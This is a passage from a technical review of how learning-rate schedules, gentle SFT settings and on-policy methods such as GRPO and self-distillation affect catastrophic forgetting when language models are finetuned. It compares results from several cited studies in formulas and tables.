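In *Finetune Once*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested "annealing", their term for a linear decay from a very small starting learning rate of 0.0000001. They finetuned three models on true-or-false questions about recent news. Compared with direct finetuning, annealing raised the general score from 3.8 to 44.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 26.4 to 46.5 for Phi-4, but lowered it from 36.3 to 27.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. It also lowered all three models' scores on the news questions by 4 to 14 points. Their formula for conventional finetuning has the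 same linear decay with a higher starting rate, so the experiment is better evidence about small rates than about decay.

### Evidence from continued pretraining

The best evidence that decay has an effect of its own comes from continued pretraining, in which a base model trains further on a large body of text from a new domain. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, trained models with 106 million to 1.7 billion weights on general web text and then on a collection of knowledge-rich text. They tracked the loss on both kinds of text under several schedules and fitted this formula:

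$$\mathcal{L}=L_0+A\,(S_1^{\text{pre}}+S_1)^{-\alpha}-C_1S_2^{\text{pre}}-C_2S_2+B\left[1-(1+E\,S_1)^{-\beta}\right]$$

$S_1$ is the sum of the learning rates in continued pretraining. $S_2$ measures decay. To compute it, start with $d_0=0$, update $d$ at each step and add up the results:

$$d_i=\lambda\,d_{i-1}+(\eta_{i-1}-\eta_i),\qquad S_2=d_1+d_2+\dots+d_t$$

Here $d_i$ is how far the learning rate has fallen by step $i$, with less weight on older decreases because $\lambda=0.999$. The superscript "pre" marks the same quantities for the original pretraining, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

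For the loss on general text, the last term describes forgetting and grows with the sum of the learning rates, regardless of their order. The term $-C_2S_2$ represents a separate benefit of decay, which Wang, Tissue and colleagues attribute to smaller oscillations as the steps shrink. If two long runs have the same sum of learning rates, the one with more decay should therefore end with a lower loss on general text.

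This benefit may be small in a short finetuning run. Most pretraining ends at a learning rate near zero, so finetuning has to raise it first, which lowers $S_2$. Changes in the rate take about 1,000 steps to lose most of their weight in $S_2$, so in a 313-step run they keep most of it, and $S_2$ is close to $-S_1$ for any schedule. If the formula holds for such short runs, the sum of the learning rates matters much more than the shape of the schedule. It may not hold, since nobody fitted it to finetuning. Loss on web text also may not show a decline in instruction-following.

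Decay also doesn't offset the forgetting caused by a high peak learning rate. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) compares keeping the rate constant at the low value where pretraining ended to raising it again and then lowering it along a cosine. The constant rate caused the least forgetting, and higher peaks caused more forgetting and more learning.

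For models that train on one dataset after another, *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) recommends schedules with a long phase at a constant learning rate, from which training can resume on new data. These schedules caused less forgetting than a new cosine cycle for each dataset. They might also help in repeated finetuning, but these experiments, too, were on continued pretraining.

### Starting small and speeding up

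A cosine schedule takes its largest steps near the beginning, when the model predicts the new data worst. Prashant and colleagues argue that these steps are the most likely to cause forgetting. Their schedule, FINCH, keeps the learning rate low while the loss is high and raises it as the loss falls.

It comes from an upper bound on forgetting. Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the average loss on the batch at step $i$. The rise in the old-task loss caused by that step satisfies

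$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}\le C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_i}+C_2\,\eta_i^2\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. For small learning rates the first term dominates. The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded, that the weights stay within a bounded region, and that the network's activation functions have bounded first and second derivatives. It also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. It has three steps:

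1. A Taylor expansion shows that one update can change the log-probability of any old answer by at most a constant times $\eta_i\|g_i\|$, plus a constant times $\eta_i^2\|g_i\|^2$, where $\|g_i\|$ is the length of the gradient.
2. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct ones. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this gap to $\sqrt{2\mathcal{L}_i}$.
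3. The gradient's length is therefore at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_i}$, and putting this into the first step gives the bound.

To keep the bound the same at every step, FINCH sets

$$\eta_i=\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_i}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets the overall size of the steps. At a loss of 4 the rate is $\kappa/2$, and at a loss of 1 it is $\kappa$. The rate doubles, but the rate times the square root of the loss is $\kappa$ both times. With a constant rate $\eta$, the same product would be $2\eta$ at a loss of 4 and $\eta$ at a loss of 1.

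The next table extends the example to a whole run in which the loss is 4 in the first half and 1 in the second. Every schedule has the same average rate $\eta$.

| Schedule | Average rate, first half | Average rate, second half | Average of rate × √loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | $1.64\eta$ | $0.36\eta$ | $1.82\eta$ |
| Constant | $\eta$ | $\eta$ | $1.50\eta$ |
| FINCH | $0.67\eta$ | $1.33\eta$ | $1.33\eta$ |

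The leading term of the bound is 27% lower for FINCH than for cosine decay, a modest difference that the bound probably exaggerates. When the loss on a single token falls from 4 to 1, the model's error on that token (one minus its probability) falls from 0.98 to 0.63, so the gradient is about 1.6 times as strong at the higher loss, not twice.

A bigger gap between theory and practice is that Prashant and colleagues trained with AdamW, as they acknowledge. AdamW rescales the gradients, so a large gradient early in training doesn't by itself produce a large step. That removes much of the theoretical reason for a lower rate at high loss, so the case for FINCH depends on its experimental results. Its growing rate might even be harmful late in training if random drift does lasting damage in proportion to $\eta^2$, as Luo and colleagues found in their artificial language.

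### How FINCH works in practice

The schedule that Prashant and colleagues actually used sets the rate to

$$\eta_i=\eta_{\text{base}}\,(\bar{\mathcal{L}}_i+\varepsilon)^{-1/2}$$

unless this is above a cap of 0.00005, in which case the rate stays at the cap. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. They chose $\eta_{\text{base}}$ by trying several values. If it is 0.00001, for example, the rate is 0.000005 at a loss of 4 and 0.00001 at a loss of 1. It reaches the cap when the loss falls to 0.04.

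The running average $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_i$ gives the newest batch a weight of only 10%. If the average is 4 and the next batch has a loss of 1, the average falls to 3.7 and the learning rate rises by about 4%. FINCH therefore follows the general trend of the loss, and a single hard or easy batch barely changes the learning rate. In a normal run, it behaves like a long warmup whose speed depends on how fast the model learns.

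### Results on new facts, science and Galician

Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on three tasks that the original models did badly on:

- **New facts.** The model learns about 200 invented authors from 4,000 questions and answers. The test has 400 reworded multiple-choice questions about the same facts.
- **Science.** The model answers multiple-choice chemistry questions.
- **Galician.** The model follows instructions in Galician, which has little text in most pretraining data. Another language model compares its answers with those of the untuned model, judging only the quality of the Galician. A score of 50% means no improvement.

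Forgetting is measured here as the average change in score on HellaSwag and WinoGrande (two tests of common sense), IFEval and MMLU. Every method except FINCH used a 5% warmup and cosine decay, and all runs lasted up to five epochs. The "small peak" runs were ordinary SFT with a lower peak learning rate. In each cell, the first number is the target-task score and the second is the average change on the four general tests, in points.

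| Task and model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with a small peak | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts, Qwen3-4B | 83.5%, −9.6 | 65.8%, −1.5 | 83.3%, +0.1 |
| New facts, Llama-3-8B | 83.3%, −9.0 | 69.5%, −1.4 | 84.3%, −1.2 |
| Science, Qwen3-4B | 62.5%, −10.9 | 56.7%, +0.6 | 65.0%, −1.6 |
| Science, Llama-3-8B | 55.8%, −9.6 | 51.7%, −0.1 | 56.7%, +1.7 |
| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 89.0%, −14.3 | 77.5%, −0.7 | 90.0%, −2.4 |
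| Galician, Llama-3-8B | 97.0%, −8.5 | 94.0%, −1.8 | 98.5%, −0.5 |

Ordinary SFT lost 61.9 points in total across the six rows, and FINCH lost 3.9, which is 93% less. FINCH also matched or slightly beat ordinary SFT on the target tasks. The small differences on science mean little because the scores are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests the test had only 120 questions.

Much of the forgetting under ordinary SFT was on IFEval, perhaps partly because the models began to write shorter answers. When Qwen3-4B learned the new facts with ordinary SFT, its average IFEval answer shrank from 1,721 to 572 characters and its accuracy fell by 9.4 points. With FINCH, its accuracy rose by 0.5 points.

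Prashant and colleagues also tested how reliable Qwen3-4B remained. TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, and HaluEval tests whether it can pick out a made-up answer. The Brier score measures how far the model's stated confidence is from its accuracy, so a higher score is worse.

| Task | Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
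| New facts | Ordinary SFT | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| New facts | FINCH | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |
| Science | Ordinary SFT | −5.9 | −15.3 | +1.4 |
| Science | FINCH | +0.2 | −0.6 | +2.6 |
| Galician | Ordinary SFT | −7.8 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| Galician | FINCH | −4.0 | +6.7 | +3.3 |

FINCH did better in every comparison except the Brier score on science. In all three tasks, though, the model's confidence became less accurate than before finetuning.

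On the new facts, the other methods either forgot more than FINCH or learned much less. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, which scored 53.5% before finetuning. DFT scales each token's gradient by the token's probability, and STM leaves the hardest tokens out of the loss.

| Method | New facts | Average change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 |
| L2 regularization | 83.5% | −5.4 |
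| Wise-FT | 82.5% | −15.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 |
| FLOW | 77.5% | −8.0 |
| TALR | 62.5% | −2.5 |
| DFT | 55.8% | −1.1 |
| STM | 53.8% | +0.6 |

Methods that give hard tokens less weight in the loss do badly here because those tokens, such as an invented author's birthplace, are what the model has to learn. FINCH leaves every token's weight unchanged.

### Is a small peak rate enough?

A small peak rate prevented almost as much forgetting as FINCH. Its losses totaled 4.9 points over the six rows, a reduction of 92%. But it did worse on the target tasks, scoring 3 to 18 points below ordinary SFT. On the new facts with Qwen3-4B, it cut forgetting from 9.6 to 1.5 points, but accuracy was only 65.8%, compared with 83.5% for ordinary SFT and 83.3% for FINCH. With 400 test questions, this gap is far too large to be chance.

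The comparison may still make small learning rates look worse than they are. Prashant and colleagues chose the ordinary SFT runs for target-task performance alone, but for the small-peak runs they took the highest rate that kept average forgetting below 2 points on validation data. A rate between those used in the two sets of runs might have given most of the accuracy with moderate forgetting. The small-peak runs also had at most five epochs, while Lin and colleagues trained for 20 epochs at their low rate.

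Joshi and colleagues, however, found that on chemistry questions from the same collection, some SFT runs with lower learning rates gained about as much as more aggressive runs and forgot little. Their models and tests were different, so this doesn't directly contradict the FINCH results. It suggests that how much a small rate limits learning depends on the task, and learning many new facts may be an especially hard case.

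Prashant and colleagues also tried gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. Lowering the limit from 1 to 0.01 hardly changed Qwen3-4B's results on the new facts. At 0.0001, average forgetting fell from 9.6 to 4.6 points, but accuracy fell to 58.5%. This is a weak test of whether smaller steps help, because AdamW's steps stay about the same size when all the gradients shrink by the same factor, whereas lowering the learning rate always shrinks the steps.

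None of these comparisons shows that FINCH works because it responds to the loss. A fixed schedule that rises in the same way might do just as well.

### What warmup does

Warmup also uses small steps, but only briefly at the start of training. The ordinary SFT runs in the FINCH experiments all had a 5% warmup and still lost 8.5 to 14.3 points on the general tests, so a short warmup was not enough to prevent forgetting at those learning rates.

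Warmup is usually used for stability. At the first step, Adam's gradient averages come from only one batch, so almost every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient.

Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, showed how harmful a large first update can be in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They finetuned it on 1 to 16 labelled images per class. On three datasets, Adam's first update was 82 to 213 times as large as that of plain gradient descent, and Adam often left the model worse than before finetuning. When they lowered Adam's learning rate so that the first updates were the same size, its average accuracy across six datasets rose from 14.5% to 76.0%. Plain gradient descent reached 74.9%.

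The lower rate applied to the whole run, so this result doesn't show that the first steps alone caused the damage. Mrabah and colleagues also report that warmup restored Adam's accuracy, which is better evidence that early steps matter. A language model finetuned on thousands of examples may be less fragile.

Curvature is another reason to start with a small learning rate. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) explains that sharpness falls during warmup, so the network can tolerate a higher rate by the time the rate peaks. In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025), curvature fell roughly in proportion to the training loss for much of early training, including in language models with 70 to 410 million weights trained with Adam. Since the highest stable rate is inversely proportional to curvature, it makes sense to raise the rate as the loss falls, much as FINCH does. But these results are about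 training stability, not forgetting.

Starting at a low learning rate may not prevent forgetting that builds up later. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, finetuned three speech recognition models on Chinese dialects for one epoch of 391 steps, at a constant learning rate without warmup. At a rate of 0.0001, errors on both the dialects and standard Mandarin rose sharply within the first few steps. Two of the models soon recovered and learned the dialects about as well as they did at 0.00001, but they stayed worse at Mandarin.

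They then changed the first 70 steps so that two of these runs avoided the early collapse. The models' Mandarin still got worse later, so the lasting damage did not require the collapse. However, the altered runs began with scaled-down copies of the original runs' updates, which may have steered them towards the same damaged weights.

Warmup length seems to matter little when training is already stable. Pareja and colleagues compared 0, 25 and 100 warmup steps and found similar results, with slightly better MMLU accuracy without warmup. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) explains a similar finding in continued pretraining by noting that a longer warmup barely changes the sum of the learning rates or the total amount of decay.

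### How to separate decay from total step size

A fair test of decay would compare runs with the same data, number of steps and sum of learning rates. A constant rate at half the cosine schedule's peak gives the same sum of rates but a different sum of squares, and lasting damage depended on the square of the rate in the experiments of Luo and colleagues. Running the cosine schedule backwards, from near zero up to the peak, matches both sums. The table gives the averages of the rate and its square over a long run, with the peak rate set to 1.

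| Schedule | Average rate | Average squared rate | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at the peak | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant at half the peak | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Constant at 61% of the peak | 0.61 | 0.375 | 0.61 |
| Cosine decay | 0.5 | 0.375 | near 0 |
| Cosine decay in reverse | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1 |

Cosine decay and its reverse use the same learning rates in the opposite order. If only the total size of the steps matters, they should cause about the same amount of forgetting. If early steps do the most damage, as Prashant and colleagues argue, the reversed schedule should cause less forgetting. If small final steps help the model settle or recover, ordinary cosine decay should cause less.

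Both could be true, since a schedule can start and end with a small learning rate. Adding a short decay to the end of the reversed run would test this, especially if IFEval were scored before and after the decay.

The comparison would also need several random seeds, and several peak rates because the best peak may differ between schedules. The runs should reach similar target-task performance; otherwise, a schedule could appear to reduce forgetting only because the model learned less. Some schedules may need more steps to reach that performance, as *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports for low learning rates.

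FINCH would need a similar test. One could record the learning rates it uses in one run, then finetune a fresh copy of the model with those rates in reverse order.

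## The cost in target-task performance

Gentle finetuning often reduces target-task performance only slightly. In one experiment by Joshi and colleagues, the gentler of two runs scored about 1 point lower on a tool-use task and kept about 9 points more general ability. But the reduction can be large. On bar-exam questions, SFT raised accuracy by 23.3 points at its best setting, but by only 7.3 points when forgetting had to stay within 2 points. The reduction seems to be largest when a task requires many new facts or a new way of answering. Researchers disagree about whether SFT causes forgetting because of its training settings or because it trains on responses the model didn't write itself.

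### Measuring gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues measure the gain on the target task as

$$\Delta_L=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{after})-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{before}) $$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}$ is accuracy on that task. $\Delta_R$ is the same difference for the general tests, so $-\Delta_R$ is forgetting. The best compromise is the setting with the highest sum, $\Delta_L+\Delta_R$. Another way to choose is to set a limit on forgetting and take the highest gain within it.

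The sum gives a point of target accuracy the same weight as a point of average general ability. That average covers nine test categories, so a 9-point loss in one category cancels only a 1-point gain in target accuracy. Someone who depends on one of those abilities may want to give it more weight.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two epochs, with warmup over the first tenth of the steps and then cosine decay. Seven peak learning rates, from 0.000005 to 0.0001, and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 gave 21 settings, each with three random seeds. There were three target tasks:

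- **Science.** The model answers multiple-choice chemistry questions. There are 2,674 training examples and 407 test questions.
- **Tool use.** The model reads a description of a software tool and a user's request, and writes the correct call to the tool. There are 4,046 training examples but only 97 test questions, so Joshi and colleagues had to choose settings on the same questions they report.
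- **Bar exam.** The model answers multiple-choice legal questions. There are 1,501 training examples with explanations and 920 test questions, many of them rewordings of training questions.

The nine general categories are code, mathematics, IFEval, MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks.

The table shows how much SFT gained with and without a limit on forgetting, in points.

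| Task | Gain when chosen for gain alone | Forgetting in that run | Gain with at most 3 points of forgetting | Gain with at most 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 36.8 | 8.5 | 35.6 | 34.6 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 25.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

On science, accepting a gain 2.2 points smaller reduced forgetting from 8.5 points to 1.4. On tool use, the setting with the highest gain was already fairly gentle. On the bar exam, more than two thirds of the gain was lost even when up to 3 points of forgetting were allowed.

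Repeating the sweep on the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave a similar pattern. At the best compromise, forgetting was 1.3 points on science, 1.6 on tool use and 5.3 on the bar exam.

### Two runs on tool use

Joshi and colleagues also compared two tool-use runs in detail, this time with a smaller set of six general tests.

| Run | Peak rate | Batch size | Tool use | General average | IFEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
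| Before finetuning | – | – | 41.2% | 65.0% | 73.3% | 64.0% |
| Gentle | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.3% | 63.5% | 69.9% | 61.2% |
| Aggressive | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.4% | 54.3% | 40.1% | 47.4% |

The aggressive run scored 1.03 points higher on tool use, a difference of one question out of 97 that could easily be chance. The gentle run kept 9.27 points more general ability, but anyone choosing by tool-use accuracy alone would have picked the aggressive run.

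These runs also test whether the total amount of training explains forgetting. The gentle run took about 506 steps and the aggressive one about 127, so their learning rates have similar sums, roughly 0.0025 and 0.0032. But forgetting was 10.7 points in the aggressive run and only 1.4 in the gentle one. The sum of the *squared* rates is about six times as high in the aggressive run, which fits the theories in which large steps do disproportionate damage. The aggressive run's larger batches made its gradients less noisy, so gradient noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

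### Why the bar exam cost more

The bar-exam dataset is the smallest of the three, so two epochs over it take the fewest steps. That may be one reason why it needed the highest learning rate. At the best compromise, all three tasks used a batch size of 16, and the learning rates added up to nearly the same total:

| Task | Update steps | Peak rate at the best compromise | Sum of rates | Forgetting, points |
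|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 188 | 0.00005 | 0.0047 | 9.9 |
| Science | 334 | 0.00003 | 0.0050 | 1.4 |
| Tool use | 506 | 0.00002 | 0.0051 | 2.8 |

With only three tasks, this could be a coincidence. But if a model needs a certain total to learn a task, a small dataset requires either larger steps or more epochs. Five epochs on the bar-exam data at a peak of 0.00002 would give the same total as two epochs at 0.00005. Joshi and colleagues didn't test this, so more epochs might have raised the 7.3-point gain that gentle training achieved in two.

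On science, a third epoch at a low learning rate increased the gain slightly and hardly changed retention, but the gain was still smaller than from two epochs at higher rates. This suggests that training longer doesn't make up for a low rate. The test isn't decisive, though, because a third epoch adds only 50% more steps, while the rates in the sweep differ by up to a factor of 20.

### Would fewer epochs prevent the forgetting?

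Joshi and colleagues found that severe forgetting starts early in training, so they concluded that training for fewer epochs would not prevent it. Their evidence comes from a model they finetuned on science and then on tool use, with a peak learning rate of 0.00005 in both stages. It reached 64.3% on tool use but lost much of what it had learned about science, starting early in the second stage. When they lowered the second stage's peak learning rate to 0.00001 and its batch size from 32 to 16, the model learned tool use and kept its science skill.

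They tracked only the science and tool-use scores during each stage and tested general capabilities at the end, so the early drop they saw was in a newly learned skill. Their early checkpoints also come from a two-epoch schedule, which makes them a poor guide to a planned one-epoch run. The result is a good reason not to rely on a one-epoch limit to offset a high learning rate, but it is weaker evidence about one epoch at a moderate rate.

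One epoch may be enough to learn the task at those higher rates. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tried one and two epochs of SFT on science, tool use and medical questions. In most cases the second epoch did not improve performance on the target task, though they still saw substantial forgetting.

### Written answers suffer most

The measured forgetting from a high learning rate depends heavily on which general tests are used. At the highest rate in the sweep by Joshi and colleagues, accuracy fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests with written answers, but by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests.

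The bar-exam run with the best compromise used a lower learning rate but had the same imbalance, losing an average of 16.0 points in the five categories with written answers and 2.4 points in the other four. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 19 points.

### The case for on-policy training

SFT trains a model on responses from people or from another model. On-policy training uses responses sampled from the model itself as it trains. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model answers a prompt, a program scores the answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Several studies argue that SFT causes forgetting because its training data is not on-policy.

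Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, finetuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights to follow instructions, answer MMLU questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. The SFT responses came from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. On MMLU, SFT raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 11.1 points and lowered its average on the other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised accuracy by 14.6 points and caused no forgetting.

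They then looked for the feature of reinforcement learning that made the difference:

- GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In most cases, removing it changed little.
- REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, learned less but usually forgot about as little as GRPO.
- SFT on correct answers sampled once from the original model still caused severe forgetting.
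- SFT on answers sampled afresh at the start of every epoch matched the target accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

The last two results are the most informative because both methods use the SFT loss and the model's own answers. They suggest that the answers have to be regenerated as the model changes. They also suggest an alternative to full reinforcement learning that takes less compute, since the model generates new data only once per epoch.

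Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain the difference by how far finetuning moves the model's predictions. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they separate.

Suppose a model answers a question with A half the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time, and both B and C are correct. If training keeps only the correct answers and preserves their proportions, the model gives B 80% of the time and C 20%. That distribution's divergence from the original is $\log 2\approx0.69$, the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. If the SFT dataset contains only answer C, the model learns to give C every time, which is equally accurate but raises the divergence to $\log 10\approx2.30$.

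Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model. The proof requires the set of distributions the model can represent to have a convenient geometric form, which is generally not the case for neural networks.

In one experiment, a small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many solutions were correct. After further training on the digits, the divergence between the original and the finetuned network explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on clothing, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

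In the digit task, SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning when it was trained on the correct labels that kept the network as close as possible to its original predictions. This complicates the case for on-policy data, because even by the paper's own account, well-chosen SFT data can also keep a model close to the original.

The link between divergence and forgetting is also weaker in other experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, and in some cases the model that had diverged further forgot less. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than an SFT model despite diverging further. When the models had adapted only a little to the new task, reinforcement learning and SFT caused similar forgetting, as expected if gentle SFT does limited damage.

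### Self-distillation from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many finetuning datasets contain only example responses. Self-distillation finetuning (SDFT), the method introduced by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, makes training on such examples on-policy. Two copies of the same model act as student and teacher:

1. The student sees a question $x$ and writes an answer $\hat y$.
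2. The teacher sees the question and the example response $y^*$. At every position in the student's answer, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDFT}}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

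where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, so it improves during training without copying every fluctuation.

The method works only if seeing a demonstration makes the model a better teacher. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and all of them with one. The teacher's predictions were also about half as far from the original model's as those of a model trained with SFT, so the student had to change less to match them.

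The next table shows target accuracy and the average on six general tests. The original model averaged 65.5% on those tests.

| Task | Target accuracy before | SFT: target, general | SDFT: target, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 32.1% | 66.2%, 53.4% | 70.2%, 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2%, 56.0% | 70.6%, 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5%, 60.2% | 40.2%, 65.4% |

SDFT did better on both measures in every row. But Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues chose each method's settings by target-task accuracy alone, and this is the main point Joshi and colleagues dispute.

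### The case for better settings

Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the reported forgetting came from settings chosen to maximise the gain on the target task. They reran two of Chen and colleagues' tasks on two Llama models, changing only the learning rate and batch size for SFT. Each cell below shows the target-task gain, followed by the average change on the other tasks, both in points.

| Model and target task | Aggressive SFT | Gentle SFT | GRPO |
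|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| 8B, instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| 1B, instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Gentle SFT removed most of the forgetting in all four cases, and on MMLU it also improved target-task performance more than aggressive SFT did. It matched GRPO for the larger model on MMLU. For the smaller model on MMLU, GRPO still produced a larger target-task gain and less forgetting. GRPO also improved the larger model's instruction-following more than gentle SFT did, with similar forgetting.

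When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001, forgetting fell, but the model didn't reach the same target accuracy, even with 10 epochs instead of two. Their low-rate runs may have trained too little. The gentle runs on the 1B model used a rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 16, while Chen and colleagues used a batch size of 64 or 128. Compared with a rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 128, the gentle settings double the rate and give eight times as many steps per epoch, so the learning rates summed over all steps are 16 times as high for the same data and number of epochs. Chen and colleagues also used answers sampled from the original model, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

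Chen and colleagues' paper gives a learning rate of 0.000005 for the 8B models, but Joshi and colleagues took 0.00005 from the training script that came with it. The higher value is more plausible, because the rerun at 0.00005 lost 25.9 points on instruction-following, close to the 27.8 that Chen and colleagues report. A run at 0.000005 with smaller batches lost only 1.6.

Widely spaced learning rates may also explain some of the forgetting in the SDFT comparison. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tried SFT at 0.000005, 0.00001 and 0.00005. Joshi and colleagues found the best compromise at 0.00003 on science and 0.00002 on tool use, both between the last two of those rates. On tool use, even someone choosing by gain alone would have picked 0.00002 if it had been an option.

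This criticism applies less to *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained dozens of models with SFT learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and compared the best available trade-offs, not just the runs with the highest gain. They found that high accuracy on science came with substantial forgetting in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues used the same chemistry dataset and a model of the same family and size, and raised accuracy from 34% to 69% with only 1.4 points of forgetting. They didn't rerun the experiments in *RL's Razor*, and the reason for the conflict is unknown. They also had trouble reproducing all of the SFT forgetting reported in the SDFT study, even when they chose settings by gain alone.

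### Where self-distillation still helps

When Joshi and colleagues tuned both methods for gain and retention, SDFT had a clear advantage only on the bar exam.

| Task | SFT, best compromise | SDFT, best compromise | SFT gain, at most 3 points of forgetting | SDFT gain, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +34.6, −1.4 | +37.0, −3.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | +28.5, −2.8 | +28.5, −2.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
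| Bar exam | +23.3, −9.9 | +26.7, −5.4 | 7.3 | 18.5 |

With the stricter 2-point limit, SDFT gained only 8.6 points on the bar exam, so it didn't remove the trade-off either. On science, SFT gained more than SDFT under that limit, 34.6 points against 31.2.

SDFT also had a wider range of learning rates between mild and severe forgetting, and its worst runs were usually less bad. But it still needed tuning for retention. On the bar exam, choosing its setting by gain alone added 0.1 points of gain and 3.1 points of forgetting.

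SDFT takes more compute and time than SFT because the model has to write an answer for every training example. Joshi and colleagues estimate that it uses 1.9 times as much training compute, and Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues report that training takes about four times as long. SDFT also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On science, it scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but 4 points higher with a 7-billion-weight model and 7 points higher with a 14-billion-weight model.

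On-policy training is therefore not necessary for low forgetting, at least on some tasks. It does seem to make low forgetting easier, and on the bar exam it allowed more learning for the same amount of forgetting. A small learning rate might work partly by keeping the model's predictions close to the original model's, as on-policy training does. The two explanations would then be compatible, but Joshi and colleagues didn't measure how far the predictions diverged.

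### Tasks that need more than gentle training

New facts are hard to teach with gentle finetuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) finetuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions. Before training, they collected 170 answers to each question from the model, using ten prompts. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct.

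The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions was usually highest after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known training examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had memorised all the training examples, and its accuracy on held-out questions had fallen.

A linear formula described the effect well:

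$$\text{accuracy}\approx36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. If half of the dataset is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. A model that has also learned the unknown half should score about 36.4%.

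Much of this loss was forgetting. When all the training facts were unknown to the original model, accuracy on the facts it knew best fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Training for 50 epochs on known facts alone did little harm, so repetition was not the main problem.

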